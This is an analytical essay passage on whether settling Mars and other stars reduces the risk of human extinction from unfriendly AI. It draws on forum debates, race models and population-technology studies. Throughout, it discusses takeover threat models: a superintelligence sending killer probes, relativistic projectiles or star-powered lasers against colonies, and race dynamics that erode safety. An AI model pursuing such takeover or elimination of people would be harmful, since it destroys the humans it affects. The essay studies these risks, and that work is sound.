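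The sceptic was not quite right that an unfriendly AI could reach settlers however far they had gone. Armstrong and Sandberg note that, because the universe is expanding, fugitives who leave for its far reaches at close to the speed of light can get so far ahead that no pursuer ever catches them. Such an escape might save a few people, or machines carrying their minds as data, but it would not help colonists who want to stay where they are.

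### Why an AI would bother

The usual reply to the objection that an AI able to reach Mars might not want to go is that almost any goal would give it a reason. In 2012, one commenter imagined a superintelligence that cares only about a single green button on Earth. It has no interest in Mars for its own sake, but colonists there might one day threaten the button, most plausibly by building a superintelligence of their own.

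Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar motive for civilisations. A civilisation might be content to leave the universe empty, but it knows that another could seize the resources there and use them against it. Since expansion takes few resources, it is safer to expand first, and a dominant group could scatter "police probes" to stop anyone else from expanding or escaping. The same reasoning applies equally to an AI that cares about the distant future.

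Kawoomba, who had started the 2012 discussion, replied that not every AI would reach the colonies. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year would give a threat 50 years away only half a percent of its full weight, and might prefer to spend everything on transforming Earth. A badly specified AI, such as one built to "save the planet", might also care only about Earth. Or the takeover might go wrong and cause a nuclear winter that destroyed both the AI and its makers.

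An AI's discounting of future threats would protect colonies less than it seems to. Even half a percent of everything the AI values could be worth more than the effort of destroying one fragile settlement. The AI would also reconsider later. When the same threat is only five years away, it counts for 59% of its full weight, so a colony that was safe while it was weak could become a target just as it grew strong enough to matter. In Kawoomba's best case, the AI always prefers some short-term project and never attacks the Mars colony.

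Kawoomba also argued that the risk to Mars must be smaller because the AIs that threaten both Earth and Mars are a subset of those that threaten Earth. Another commenter asked why an AI should be more likely to ignore space travel than to ignore people dressed in green. The AIs that threaten people in green are also a subset, yet nobody recommends green clothes as protection, though they are far cheaper than a Mars colony. This is a good answer to the subset argument, which shows only that the risk to Mars is no larger, not whether the difference is a half or a millionth. It is less effective against Kawoomba's specific examples, because reaching Mars takes fuel, time and a working space programme, while killing someone in a green coat is no harder than killing someone in a blue one.

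Rendall had a similar exchange in 2024 with a commenter called titotal, who doubted that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down the last remnants of humanity. But one that did could send killer probes, which are much easier to send than colonists. Rendall thought it would take "a strange set of motives" to attack hermits elsewhere in the solar system. Titotal answered that the same doubt applies on Earth, because an AI would also need a reason to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. If it would kill them because it wants all available matter for computing, it has the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto. So anyone who believes that an AI would kill everyone on Earth has little reason to think it would spare the colonies.

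That is the strongest point in the exchange, but it overlooks that the Sentinelese, unlike the colonists, live on Earth. An AI could kill the Sentinelese without taking any interest in them, by covering the Earth with factories and ruining the air. Those side effects would not reach Mars, but others might if the AI kept growing. A swarm of solar collectors like Armstrong and Sandberg's, built from Mercury and catching most of the Sun's light, would leave Mars in the dark. A colony with nuclear power might survive that for a time, but the AI could use Mars as its next source of raw material. A colony at another star would be too far away to be harmed by accident, so an AI would have to go there on purpose.

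Partial success at alignment could also save the colonies, if the builders could make an AI leave Mars alone. But if they could do that, it is hard to see why they couldn't also make it leave part of Earth alone, such as Australia.

### Attack and defence at a distance

An AI that attacked the colonies would have a harder time if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than taking or destroying it. If the reverse is true, space is offence-dominant. Rendall noted that international relations scholars disagree about whether anyone can measure this balance on Earth, but that most of those who find the idea useful think the balance favours defence. Distance should help the defender further, because an attacker has to carry everything while the defender can use whatever is nearby. In a separate online debate about conflict over distant resources, one participant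 put the chance that space will be defence-dominant at about 80%.

Jordan Stone replied to Rendall with the opposite view, that destruction will always beat defence at the limits of technology. Stone's examples included a laser, which travels at the speed of light and so arrives without warning. Another commenter, Arepo, answered that somebody has to build the laser somewhere. Defenders can spot a nearby laser beforehand, and a distant one is hard to aim and focus. Arepo cited an estimate that lasers are effective up to about one light-second away against targets that can dodge.

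A domed city can't move out of the way, so that limit doesn't protect Mars. The danger depends on how far the beam spreads. An infrared laser with a lens one kilometre across could focus on a spot about 130 metres wide on Mars at its closest, small enough to target a single building. At the distance of Proxima, the same beam would be nearly eight times as wide as the Earth. This fits a view Rendall quotes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney thinks beams from giant lasers might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as a ballistic missile crosses the Earth, but that greater distances would prevent such sudden attacks.

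Even if defending a colony takes far fewer resources than attacking it, an attacker with enough resources can still win. If holding Mars takes a hundredth of the resources needed to capture it, the colony is safe from an enemy with 50 times its resources, but not from one with 5,000 times as much. A million people on Mars would face an AI in control of an economy built for eight billion, a ratio of about 8,000 to one before the AI had improved anything. The colony would also have few places to retreat to. As titotal argued, people on other planets are easier to kill than people on Earth because their surroundings are already deadly, and a present-day spacecraft needs only about ten years to reach even Pluto.

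An AI attacking a colony around another star couldn't bring Earth's economy with it. It could send probes, but a 30-gram probe has little military power by itself. The danger is that one lands unnoticed on an asteroid and starts building, which would give the attacker local resources too. The defenders would have a decent chance of preventing this if they had already filled their system with sensors and could destroy anything that arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a braking probe to give off a brief, recognisable burst of radiation, which a young colony with a few telescopes might easily miss.

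Distance is a better defence against an AI that wants a colony's resources than against one that only wants to remove a rival. To take the resources, the AI's machines have to stop when they arrive, and at half the speed of light nearly all of the 35 tonnes launched goes into stopping 30 grams. If the AI only wants to destroy the colony, its machines can strike at full speed. The same launch mass can then carry about a million times as much payload, and each kilogram releases about as much energy on impact as three million tonnes of TNT. Hitting a city from four light years away would be extremely difficult, but a superintelligence could send many projectiles that correct their course on the way.

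An AI that fails once can also try again. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 succeeded. Colonists could reduce that risk by improving their defences faster than the AI improved its attacks. They would have months or a few years to do this on Mars, and perhaps decades at Proxima. But without a friendly superintelligence of their own, they would still be competing with a machine far more intelligent than they were.

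## The view that more settlements mean more chances of disaster

An AI that can reach every world is a danger to every world, wherever somebody builds it. Suppose that people make n independent attempts to build advanced AI, one on each world, and that each attempt has a probability p of producing an AI that kills everyone everywhere. Humanity survives only if all n attempts go well, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of disaster is therefore

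1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 and there are ten worlds, the chance that all ten attempts go well is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance of disaster is about 0.65.

People who think that colonies protect humanity would take the same ten worlds and 10% risk and calculate pⁿ, which gives one chance in ten billion. The two sides get different results only because they disagree about whether a disaster would stay on the world where it starts.

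| Independent attempts | Chance of disaster, 10% risk each | Chance of disaster, 1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

While the total is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. For ten worlds to be as safe together as one world with a 10% risk, each would have to get its own risk down to about 1%. (This takes for granted that p doesn't fall as the worlds multiply, which people who think the risk depends on total research effort would dispute.)

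A single colony on Mars would increase the danger fairly modestly. If a Martian attempt were as risky as Earth's, the danger would rise from 10% to 19%. With the 2% Martian risk from the example near the start, it would rise to 11.8%. The argument becomes alarming with a great many worlds, and most people who make it have been thinking of a whole galaxy.

### A galaxy full of chances

Charlie Stross, a science fiction writer, described in 2015 how a single malicious civilisation could sterilise the galaxy. Cooper's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes the method. Someone launches a spacecraft that can repair and copy itself. It flies to another star and takes the planets apart to build a vast swarm of solar-powered computers, which search the neighbouring stars for signs of life, such as oxygen in an atmosphere or artificial radio signals. If they find any,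 they fire an array of lasers at it, powered by all the energy of their star.

According to Cooper, the lasers could hit targets hundreds of light years away and would need under an hour to destroy a planet the size of Earth. Blowing the Earth apart would actually take the Sun's whole output for about a week, but ten seconds of that output would boil the oceans and kill the people living there.

Stross's machine is close to an unfriendly AI, and his argument holds whatever the details of the lasers, because one civilisation out of millions is enough to cause the disaster. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) builds on this point and covers disasters that could end a civilisation of any size. Stone excluded those that a species can escape by spreading out, such as asteroid impacts and supernovas, which left ten kinds that might still reach everywhere.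 Several depend on speculative physics, but Stone was certain that superintelligence is possible and put the chance that it could end a galactic civilisation at 80%.

Stone thought that someone who builds an unfriendly AI need not be malicious, and that the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI built to end all suffering would be particularly hard to defend against because it might not care about its own survival, in which case threats would not deter it.

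Stone concluded that a galactic civilisation will sooner or later have such a disaster, however small the risk from each star system. That is true only if the total risk stays above some fixed level. If the total were 1% this century and halved every century after that, the chance of ever having a disaster would be just under 2%. But more settlements would raise the total. If the number of worlds doubled every century while the risk from each one halved, the total would stay at 1% a century, and humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 centuries.

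Ord, who thinks worlds share nearly all of the danger from AI, had not noticed this effect before reading a draft. In a comment under Stone's post, Ord wrote that if humanity settled 100 billion star systems, it would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk every century. Ord thought it might not be very hard to reduce the risk to 1% a century within a few centuries. But each of the 100 billion systems would have to reduce its own risk to 0.00000000001% a century to keep the total near that level, and it is much less clear that anyone could do that.

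Ord also offered a simple model in which new settlements first help and then harm. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so the local disasters end humanity only if they strike every planet in the same century. The risk per century with n planets is then roughly

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

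The first term shrinks very quickly and the second grows slowly, so the total is lowest at about six planets. Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, and people worried about AI would think one in a million is far too low. The last column of the table shows what happens if each planet has a 1% chance per century of destroying everyone.

| Planets | Risk per century, Ord's numbers | Risk per century, 1% chance of destroying everyone |
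|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

In the 1% case, adding a second planet greatly lowers the risk, but adding a third raises it slightly. If p is a planet's chance of destroying only itself and q its chance of destroying everyone, a second planet lowers the risk as long as q is less than p/(1 + p). With p at 10%, q has to be below about 9.1%. So under this model, the sceptics are right about a first colony only if unfriendly AI, or something equally far-reaching, makes up at least about half of the danger a planet faces. Many people who worry about AI think its share is that large, but few of them think a small Mars colony would be as likely as Earth to build an unfriendly AI.

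Ord suggested that most settlements could be kinds that can't trigger a galactic disaster. They might contain only machines, people living happily with simple technology, or people in virtual worlds who can't affect anything outside. But these settlements would be poor at defending themselves or rebuilding after a disaster elsewhere.

### When the chances are not independent

A commenter, MichaelStJules, suspected that Stone was treating the disasters as more independent than they are. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a friendly AI, but it is probably about equally hard everywhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is easy and no attempt fails, and a 50% chance that it is hard and each attempt has a 20% risk of disaster. A single attempt still has a 10% risk overall. Ten attempts, however, have a 45% risk instead of the 65% they would have if the risks were independent, and even a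 million attempts can't raise it above 50%.

The longer a civilisation survives, the more confident it can be that it lives in the easy kind of universe. Stone accepted this, but replied that people can't tell from survival alone whether the risk is zero or tiny, and that with enough worlds, even a tiny risk on each is fatal. If each of 100 billion worlds had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, about a hundred of them would cause one.

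Another commenter, OscarD, suggested that making the worlds more alike might reduce the risk, though perhaps also liberty and variety. If every world used the same AI design, and that design had a 10% chance of being unfriendly, the chance of disaster would be 10% however many worlds there were. Sharing a design normally makes refuges less safe, but it removes no protection against an AI that would reach all of them anyway. A colony that expects to be unreachable should therefore develop its own AI methods or none, while one that expects to be reachable would do better to copy whatever has worked on Earth.

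Stone has since reduced the argument to three conditions. Having many settlements is dangerous only if their actors are powerful enough to cause a disaster that spreads everywhere, divergent (they act independently and may come to want different things), and abundant. If any one condition fails, the danger diminishes. Limiting the resources that any civilisation may own might prevent disasters that need the energy of a whole star, but it would do less about AI, because building a superintelligence probably takes much less energy.

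Divergence looks easier to prevent, and Stone counts convergence among the strongest reasons to worry less. If advanced civilisations tend to discover the same moral truths, or face the same incentives, they may all refrain from experiments that could kill everybody. Joseph Chu, commenting under Stone's 2025 post, speculated that game theory might even contain proofs, still unknown to us, that any rational civilisation has strong reasons to cooperate. But agreement about values only protects people from deliberate disasters. The team that built the paperclip machine in Bostrom's thought experiment meant well, and Ord stressed that the risk of accidents grows with the number of settlements even if all of them are well coordinated.

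The physics drew more criticism. A commenter, Sharmake, thought that most of the disasters on the list either could be defended against or depended on shaky physics, and suggested that the post should have described "unacknowledged tail risks" instead of probable doom. Lukas Finnveden objected to Stone's 50% figure for vacuum collapse. Stone had reasoned that sufficiently advanced technology can cause vacuum collapse if the laws of physics allow it. Finnveden answered that the laws of physics also describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which nobody could make because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

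These are good objections to Stone's longer list, but they barely affect the argument about AI, which needs no new physics. That argument depends on whether a superintelligence on one world could overcome the defences of the rest. Finnveden's best guess was that it couldn't, because defenders can move unpredictably and make themselves hard to hit from far away. Finnveden also thought that an advanced civilisation could spot hostile self-copying machines and destroy them before they grew dangerous. An established civilisation could perhaps do that, but a young Mars colony could not, so this reply applies least to the colonies that people might build in the next few centuries.

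Earth's survival may be some evidence about this risk. If other civilisations are common and a single one can wreck a galaxy, one of them should have wrecked ours already. Chu took Earth's survival as a sign that we are alone, that the dangers are exaggerated, or that benign aliens are protecting us. Stone replied that people can only find themselves in places that haven't been wrecked yet, so their survival doesn't show that the dangers are small. Stone is right that survival is weak evidence, which makes it hard to learn about galactic disasters from observation.

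### Racing between worlds

In the argument so far, more settlements multiply the danger without changing how carefully anyone works. The sceptic in the 2012 thread thought that more settlements would also make people less careful. The people of one planet can agree to delay an AI until they are confident that it is safe, and can stop rogue projects, but scattered worlds have no common police. Colonists who fear that a hostile AI may arrive from another world will also want to finish their own first, since they presume that theirs is the safe one.

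Policing Mars from Earth would be slow, because an inspector who had just missed a launch window would take nearly three years to arrive. Inspectors living permanently on Mars would be much quicker, but they would depend for their air on the people they were inspecting.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first powerful AI affects caution. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works properly with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by lowering its safety level.

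Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But when it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, it now has an extra risk ε of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

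s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a value of s above 1. In this case only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) matters, so doubling the number of teams is as bad as doubling the enmity between them. A colony that doubles the number of teams therefore adds no danger if better relations halve the enmity.

The results are worse when teams know more. These figures come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity and μ = 2:

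| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

A third team raises the risk of disaster a lot, but an eleventh would raise it by less than two percentage points in each column. If Earth already has ten hostile teams, a laboratory on Mars can hardly make the race more dangerous.

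Extra teams can lower the danger only when each team knows just its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. If skill matters less and μ is 1, the chance rises from 56% to 72%. A colony could therefore reduce the danger of a race that depends mainly on skill, although such races are fairly safe to begin with.

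The race argument and the counting argument describe different situations, though people often confuse them. In the race argument, only the winning team's AI matters, and the other teams make it more dangerous by causing its builders to hurry. In the counting argument, every attempt goes ahead, and each adds another chance of disaster. If the first AI, friendly or not, prevented all later ones, only the race argument would apply.

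A race also requires an advantage to finishing first, and that advantage is smaller between stars. If Earth's AI takes at least four years to reach Proxima Centauri, a colony there that is three years behind can still have its own AI ready when Earth's arrives. The colonists would have less reason to skip safety tests to save a few months. An AI might reach Mars by radio in minutes, so a lead of a week could be decisive there.

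### Would distance calm a race?

In the model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, so distance might help by hiding what they are doing. Mars is probably too close for that, because news would arrive within minutes and traders and migrants would bring more information. A colony around another star would be much better hidden, because anything its people learned about Earth would be at least four years old.

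The benefit would be small in any case. Distance can hide teams' capabilities from each other, which corresponds to moving from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. That lowers the danger from 42% to 33% for two teams and by less than one percentage point for five. The large improvement in the table comes when teams don't know even their own capability, and distance can't bring that about.

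With milder enmity, hiding capability from rivals can even raise the chance of disaster. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance is 42% when two teams know each other's capability and 56% when each knows only its own. A team that knows it is far ahead has no need to take risks, but it may take them anyway if it doesn't know how far behind its rival is.

That more or less happened with the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but Germany never came near to producing a weapon. When this became clear in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, though nearly everyone else stayed. In the race model, every team knows how many rivals it has and how capable they are likely to be, so nobody panics over an imaginary rival. Settlers who had heard nothing from Earth for years might well imagine one. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to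 build trust and so to reach the agreements that would end the race.

### Worlds that mean well

If enmity is zero, nobody in the race model cuts corners. But many friendly worlds could still be more dangerous than one because of what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several groups all want the best for humanity, and each has to judge whether an AI is safe to switch on. Their judgements contain errors, and any one group can act alone, so the group with the most optimistic error effectively makes the decision.

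For example, suppose the AI is too dangerous to use, and each group has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. If five groups decide separately, the chance that at least one switches it on is 58%. With ten, it is 83%. If the five groups all followed a majority vote instead, the chance would be 3%.

Distance does little to prevent a vote, at least within the solar system, since Earth and Mars can exchange arguments and ballots in an afternoon. It is harder to get the losers to respect the result when nobody can stop them. As with the counting argument, voting also helps only if the groups' errors are fairly independent. If all five groups rely on the same faulty safety test, they will all make the same mistake.

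Ord similarly distinguished the danger of a larger population from the danger of more settlements. A well-governed star system can restrain its most irresponsible citizen, but a galaxy may be only as safe as its most irresponsible star system. Doubling the population under one government may therefore add little danger, while doubling the number of governments could double the danger. This is the sceptics' best reason for counting settlements instead of people, but it depends entirely on how well governments control what happens inside their borders.

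### Colonies beyond anyone's control

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Phil Torres have made a wider case against settling space, much of it about war. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired an article by Torres in the journal *Futures*, which Torres followed with an essay for general readers in *Nautilus*. According to the excerpt reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), people who spread from Earth to Mars and then to other stars will develop their own cultures, languages and governments. Torres concluded that this could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

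The reasoning comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people with no common power over them fear one another and have reason to strike first. Torres thought that distant worlds would always be in that position, because no government could rule across such distances. This adds a motive to the AI race, since worlds that fear a surprise attack will want the strongest weapon available, and a superintelligence would be a very strong one. A treaty banning superintelligence would do little unless somebody could enforce it everywhere.

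It is less clear how soon Earth would lose control. Stone recalled Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would already be the point of no return, because its culture would drift away from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control what it did. But independence comes in degrees. A colony that can survive without Earth may still want Earth's medicines, films and scientific papers, and threatening to withhold them would give Earth some influence.

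Torres wanted people to put off settling space for as long as possible. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that Torres's Hobbesian picture is largely wrong, and that the real danger is that people will take such warnings too seriously and delay or prevent a great future. Ćirković has particular reason to dislike delay because, by a calculation Nautilus reports, some 10⁴⁶ people per century could come into existence if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own.

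That number is a weaker argument against waiting than it appears. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a century's delay gives up a ten-millionth of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than one in ten million. Ćirković has a stronger argument about prevention, since people who have waited a century for perfect safety may find equally good reasons to wait for another. The case for waiting is also weaker if people on Earth use the time poorly.

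### How well one planet coordinates

The coordination argument rests on a comparison between scattered colonies and a planet whose people can agree to slow AI development and can stop anyone who refuses. Earth in 2026 was not much like that. AI companies kept competing with one another, and so did the United States and China, although companies made voluntary safety commitments, the two governments talked about AI, and people inside the industry called for a slower pace.

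Voluntary commitments have the least effect on the developers that add most to the risk in the counting argument. If nine out of ten developers cut their risk from 10% to 1% and the tenth doesn't, the chance of disaster falls from 65% to about 18%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the tenth. Talks between governments have a better chance of covering every developer, but only if they lead to rules that each side can check.

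Still, Earth has means of control that a group of planets would lack. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so a few governments could together restrict the supply. Inspectors can reach almost any laboratory within a day or two. The limited spread of nuclear weapons shows that such methods can work reasonably well without a world government. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. AI would probably be harder to control because people can copy software, unlike enriched uranium.

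A Mars colony would therefore mainly threaten the safety that Earth could gain by merging its AI projects, which it has not yet done. In the race model, an eleventh hostile team on Mars adds almost no danger if Earth already has ten. If Earth had merged its teams into one project, there would be no race, and a hostile Martian rival could then raise the danger from zero to 33% or 42%, by the figures above. But people who had united Earth's AI projects would also be in the best position to agree on terms with the colonists before they left, including who may build an AI and who may inspect it.

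## Whether total research effort matters more than the number of places

In the counting argument, every new settlement adds a full-sized risk of its own. People who hold the researcher-time view object that moving a hundred researchers from California to Mars doesn't change how many researchers humanity has.

A little algebra shows why the objection is attractive. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens per unit of time or effort, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose each researcher-year has the same small chance h of producing a superintelligence. L researchers in one place then have a chance of about hL per year. If they divide equally among n places, each place has L/n researchers, and the chance that somebody somewhere succeeds in a given year is

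n × h × L/n = hL.

Dividing the same number of researchers among more places doesn't change the overall chance of success. If h, each researcher's chance of success per year, is one in a million, then 10,000 researchers have a combined chance of 1% a year, or about 63% over a century. If they are split into ten separate groups of 1,000, each group has a 9.5% chance over the century, but the chance that at least one group succeeds is still about 63%.

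The counting argument gives a different answer because it keeps each world's risk at 10% as the number of worlds grows. If the 10% comes from a fixed amount of research, dividing that research equally among ten worlds leaves each with a risk of about 1.05%, and the total risk stays at 10%.

A colony with extra researchers would still add some danger, in proportion to its size. A million people on Mars would be one eight-thousandth of Earth's population. If the same share of them worked on AI as on Earth, they would raise a 10% risk to about 10.001%. The invented example near the start gave Mars a 2% risk. On this view, the colonists would have to do nearly a fifth as much AI research as everyone on Earth to create that much risk.

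The algebra assumes that all the groups are equally careful, that the hazard is proportional to effort, and that every researcher can build on the same results. Differences in care matter less when the colony is small. Suppose a tenth of the superintelligences that people on Earth might build would be unfriendly. Even if all of the colony's would be, each would be only ten times as likely to be unfriendly as one from Earth. With an eight-thousandth of Earth's researchers, the colony would add about one eight-hundredth to the danger, or more if skipping precautions also sped up its work. The assumptions about effort and shared results are shakier.

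### When worlds keep their results to themselves

Under a constant hazard, past research doesn't improve this year's chance of success. Real researchers build on earlier work, so their chances depend partly on whose work they can see.

At the opposite extreme, suppose building superintelligence takes exactly 1,000,000 researcher-years. If 10,000 researchers pool their results, they finish in 100 years. If they live on ten worlds that never communicate, each group of 1,000 has to do the whole job itself, which takes 1,000 years. Isolation delays superintelligence by 900 years, but each of the ten worlds then builds its own.

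The delay shrinks if the groups grow. If each group added 1% more researchers a year, the pooled group would finish in about 70 years and the isolated groups in about 240. The groups would also differ in luck and skill, and the date of the first arrival depends on the fastest group.

However, if ten worlds share all their research results, all ten will know how to build a superintelligence at about the same time, and each can decide for itself whether to do so. The table assumes that any given design has a 10% chance of being unfriendly and that no world's AI stops the others.

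| Arrangement | First superintelligence | Chance that at least one is unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| One joint project | Year 100 | 10% |
| Ten worlds share research and all copy one design | Year 100 | 10% |
| Ten worlds share research, but each finishes its own design | About year 100 | Up to 65% |
| Ten isolated worlds | Year 1,000 | Up to 65% |

The two sides in 2012 were therefore partly answering different questions. Researcher-time mainly affects when superintelligence becomes possible, and the number of independent groups mainly affects how many times somebody takes the risk. The third row is the worst because it combines an early date with many separate designs. It is also the closest to how rival companies and countries behave when they read each other's papers.

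The long delay in the last row gives people nine more centuries of life, but it doesn't by itself make the AIs any safer. If every group spends a tenth of its effort on safety, each isolated world will have done 100,000 researcher-years of safety work when it finishes, as much as the joint project would have done by year 100.

### Duplicated work and diminishing returns

Twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, an economist's study of the past million years, used a general equation from another economist, Charles Jones:

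yearly advance in technology = g × Lᵃ × Aᵇ,

where L is the number of people, A is the level of technology they already have, and g measures how productive each person is. If a is less than 1, extra people get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. If it is more than 1, they help each other, perhaps because they can specialise. The other exponent, b, describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier.

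If the hazard of building a superintelligence follows the same rule, dividing researchers among n places multiplies the total hazard by n¹⁻ᵃ. The number of places has no effect only when a is 1.

| Value of a | Total hazard with two places | Total hazard with ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong crowding) | 1.41 times as high | 3.16 times as high |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 (researchers help each other) | 0.87 times as high | 0.63 times as high |

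The figure of 1.2 comes from Kremer, who found that it fits both the long history of population growth and modern growth rates. It applies to whole populations and all kinds of technology, so it is a poor guide to AI laboratories, where hundreds of people may be waiting to use the same computers.

The cause of the crowding matters too. If large groups waste time on meetings, small groups on separate worlds might get more done. If people unknowingly repeat each other's work, separation makes this worse, and most of the extra discoveries are duplicates. Duplicates don't speed up progress, but they still add to the danger, since a second superintelligence is no less dangerous because somebody else built one first.

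Groups that work apart for a while may also develop different ideas. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models several populations that innovate separately, then make further innovations by combining their knowledge when people migrate between them. Two worlds with different approaches to AI could gain in the same way from occasional exchange, so partial isolation might slow research less than the simple sums suggest.

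### More settlements and more people

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of researchers, but settlers have children, and new worlds give their population room to grow. In the very long run this nearly ends the dispute, because a galaxy with 100 billion inhabited systems would have vastly more researchers and places than Earth.

Space colonies would add little to total research effort over the next few centuries. A colony that starts with a million people and grows by 1% a year needs about 900 years to reach eight billion. At 2% a year it needs about 450. The first settlers also come from Earth, so they relocate research effort without adding to it.

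Kremer's theory supports the idea that more people make more discoveries. In it, each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. Kremer allowed that crowding can make people poorer and that poor people may do less research, but calculated that extra people would slow technology down only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Over short periods, though, institutions and wealth matter more than numbers. Colonists who have to make their own air may have few people to spare for AI, but someone in the 2012 thread suggested that extreme environments may force technology to develop faster, as the Second World War did.

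### Regions that the sea cut off

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges, and for more than 11,000 years people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had almost no contact with each other. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If technology depends on the number of possible inventors, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have been the most advanced when Europeans re-established contact around 1500.

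Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania, whose people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers. If size had no effect on technology, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of getting the four regions in that order. Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, ranks last because its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Including it lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

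Kremer also used the theory to predict each region's population density, assuming that better technology feeds more people. The predictions in the last column come from a model tuned to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
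| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but underestimates the density of the Americas by a factor of about six. The odds of 1 in 24 also overstate the evidence, because the regions differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would have helped its people whatever their number. Four or five regions are too few to separate these causes.

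By Kremer's account, Britain fell behind the Continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants then brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so the islanders did not have to invent either. A backward colony that regained contact with Earth might likewise catch up all at once.

### Fishing tackle and population

In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied a smaller version of the same question by counting the fishing tools that people in ten Pacific island groups used when Europeans first arrived, and the parts in each tool. Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which had one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which had 16.

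Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Going by those two cases alone, a population has to be about ten times as large to have twice as many kinds of tool.

Contact mattered as well. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 tools, while the remote Santa Cruz group had almost as many people but only 24. This comparison is more useful for space colonies because it suggests that a small place can do quite well if it keeps in touch with others.

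Another anthropologist, Joseph Henrich, had already proposed an explanation. Learners copy the most skilled person they can find, but usually end up slightly less skilled than that person. In a large group, somebody occasionally does better than the teacher, and the next generation copies that person instead. In a small group, this may happen too rarely to make up for the mistakes in copying, so people slowly lose their more difficult skills.

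In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both the explanation and much of the evidence. They argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, so the size of the group may make little difference. Of the eight studies they found that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population. They also disputed that Tasmanians lost complex skills. The only tools Tasmanians definitely gave up were bone points, which are easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy canoes they kept making. An earlier analysis, *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, also concluded that the Tasmanian and Pacific data don't support Henrich's model.

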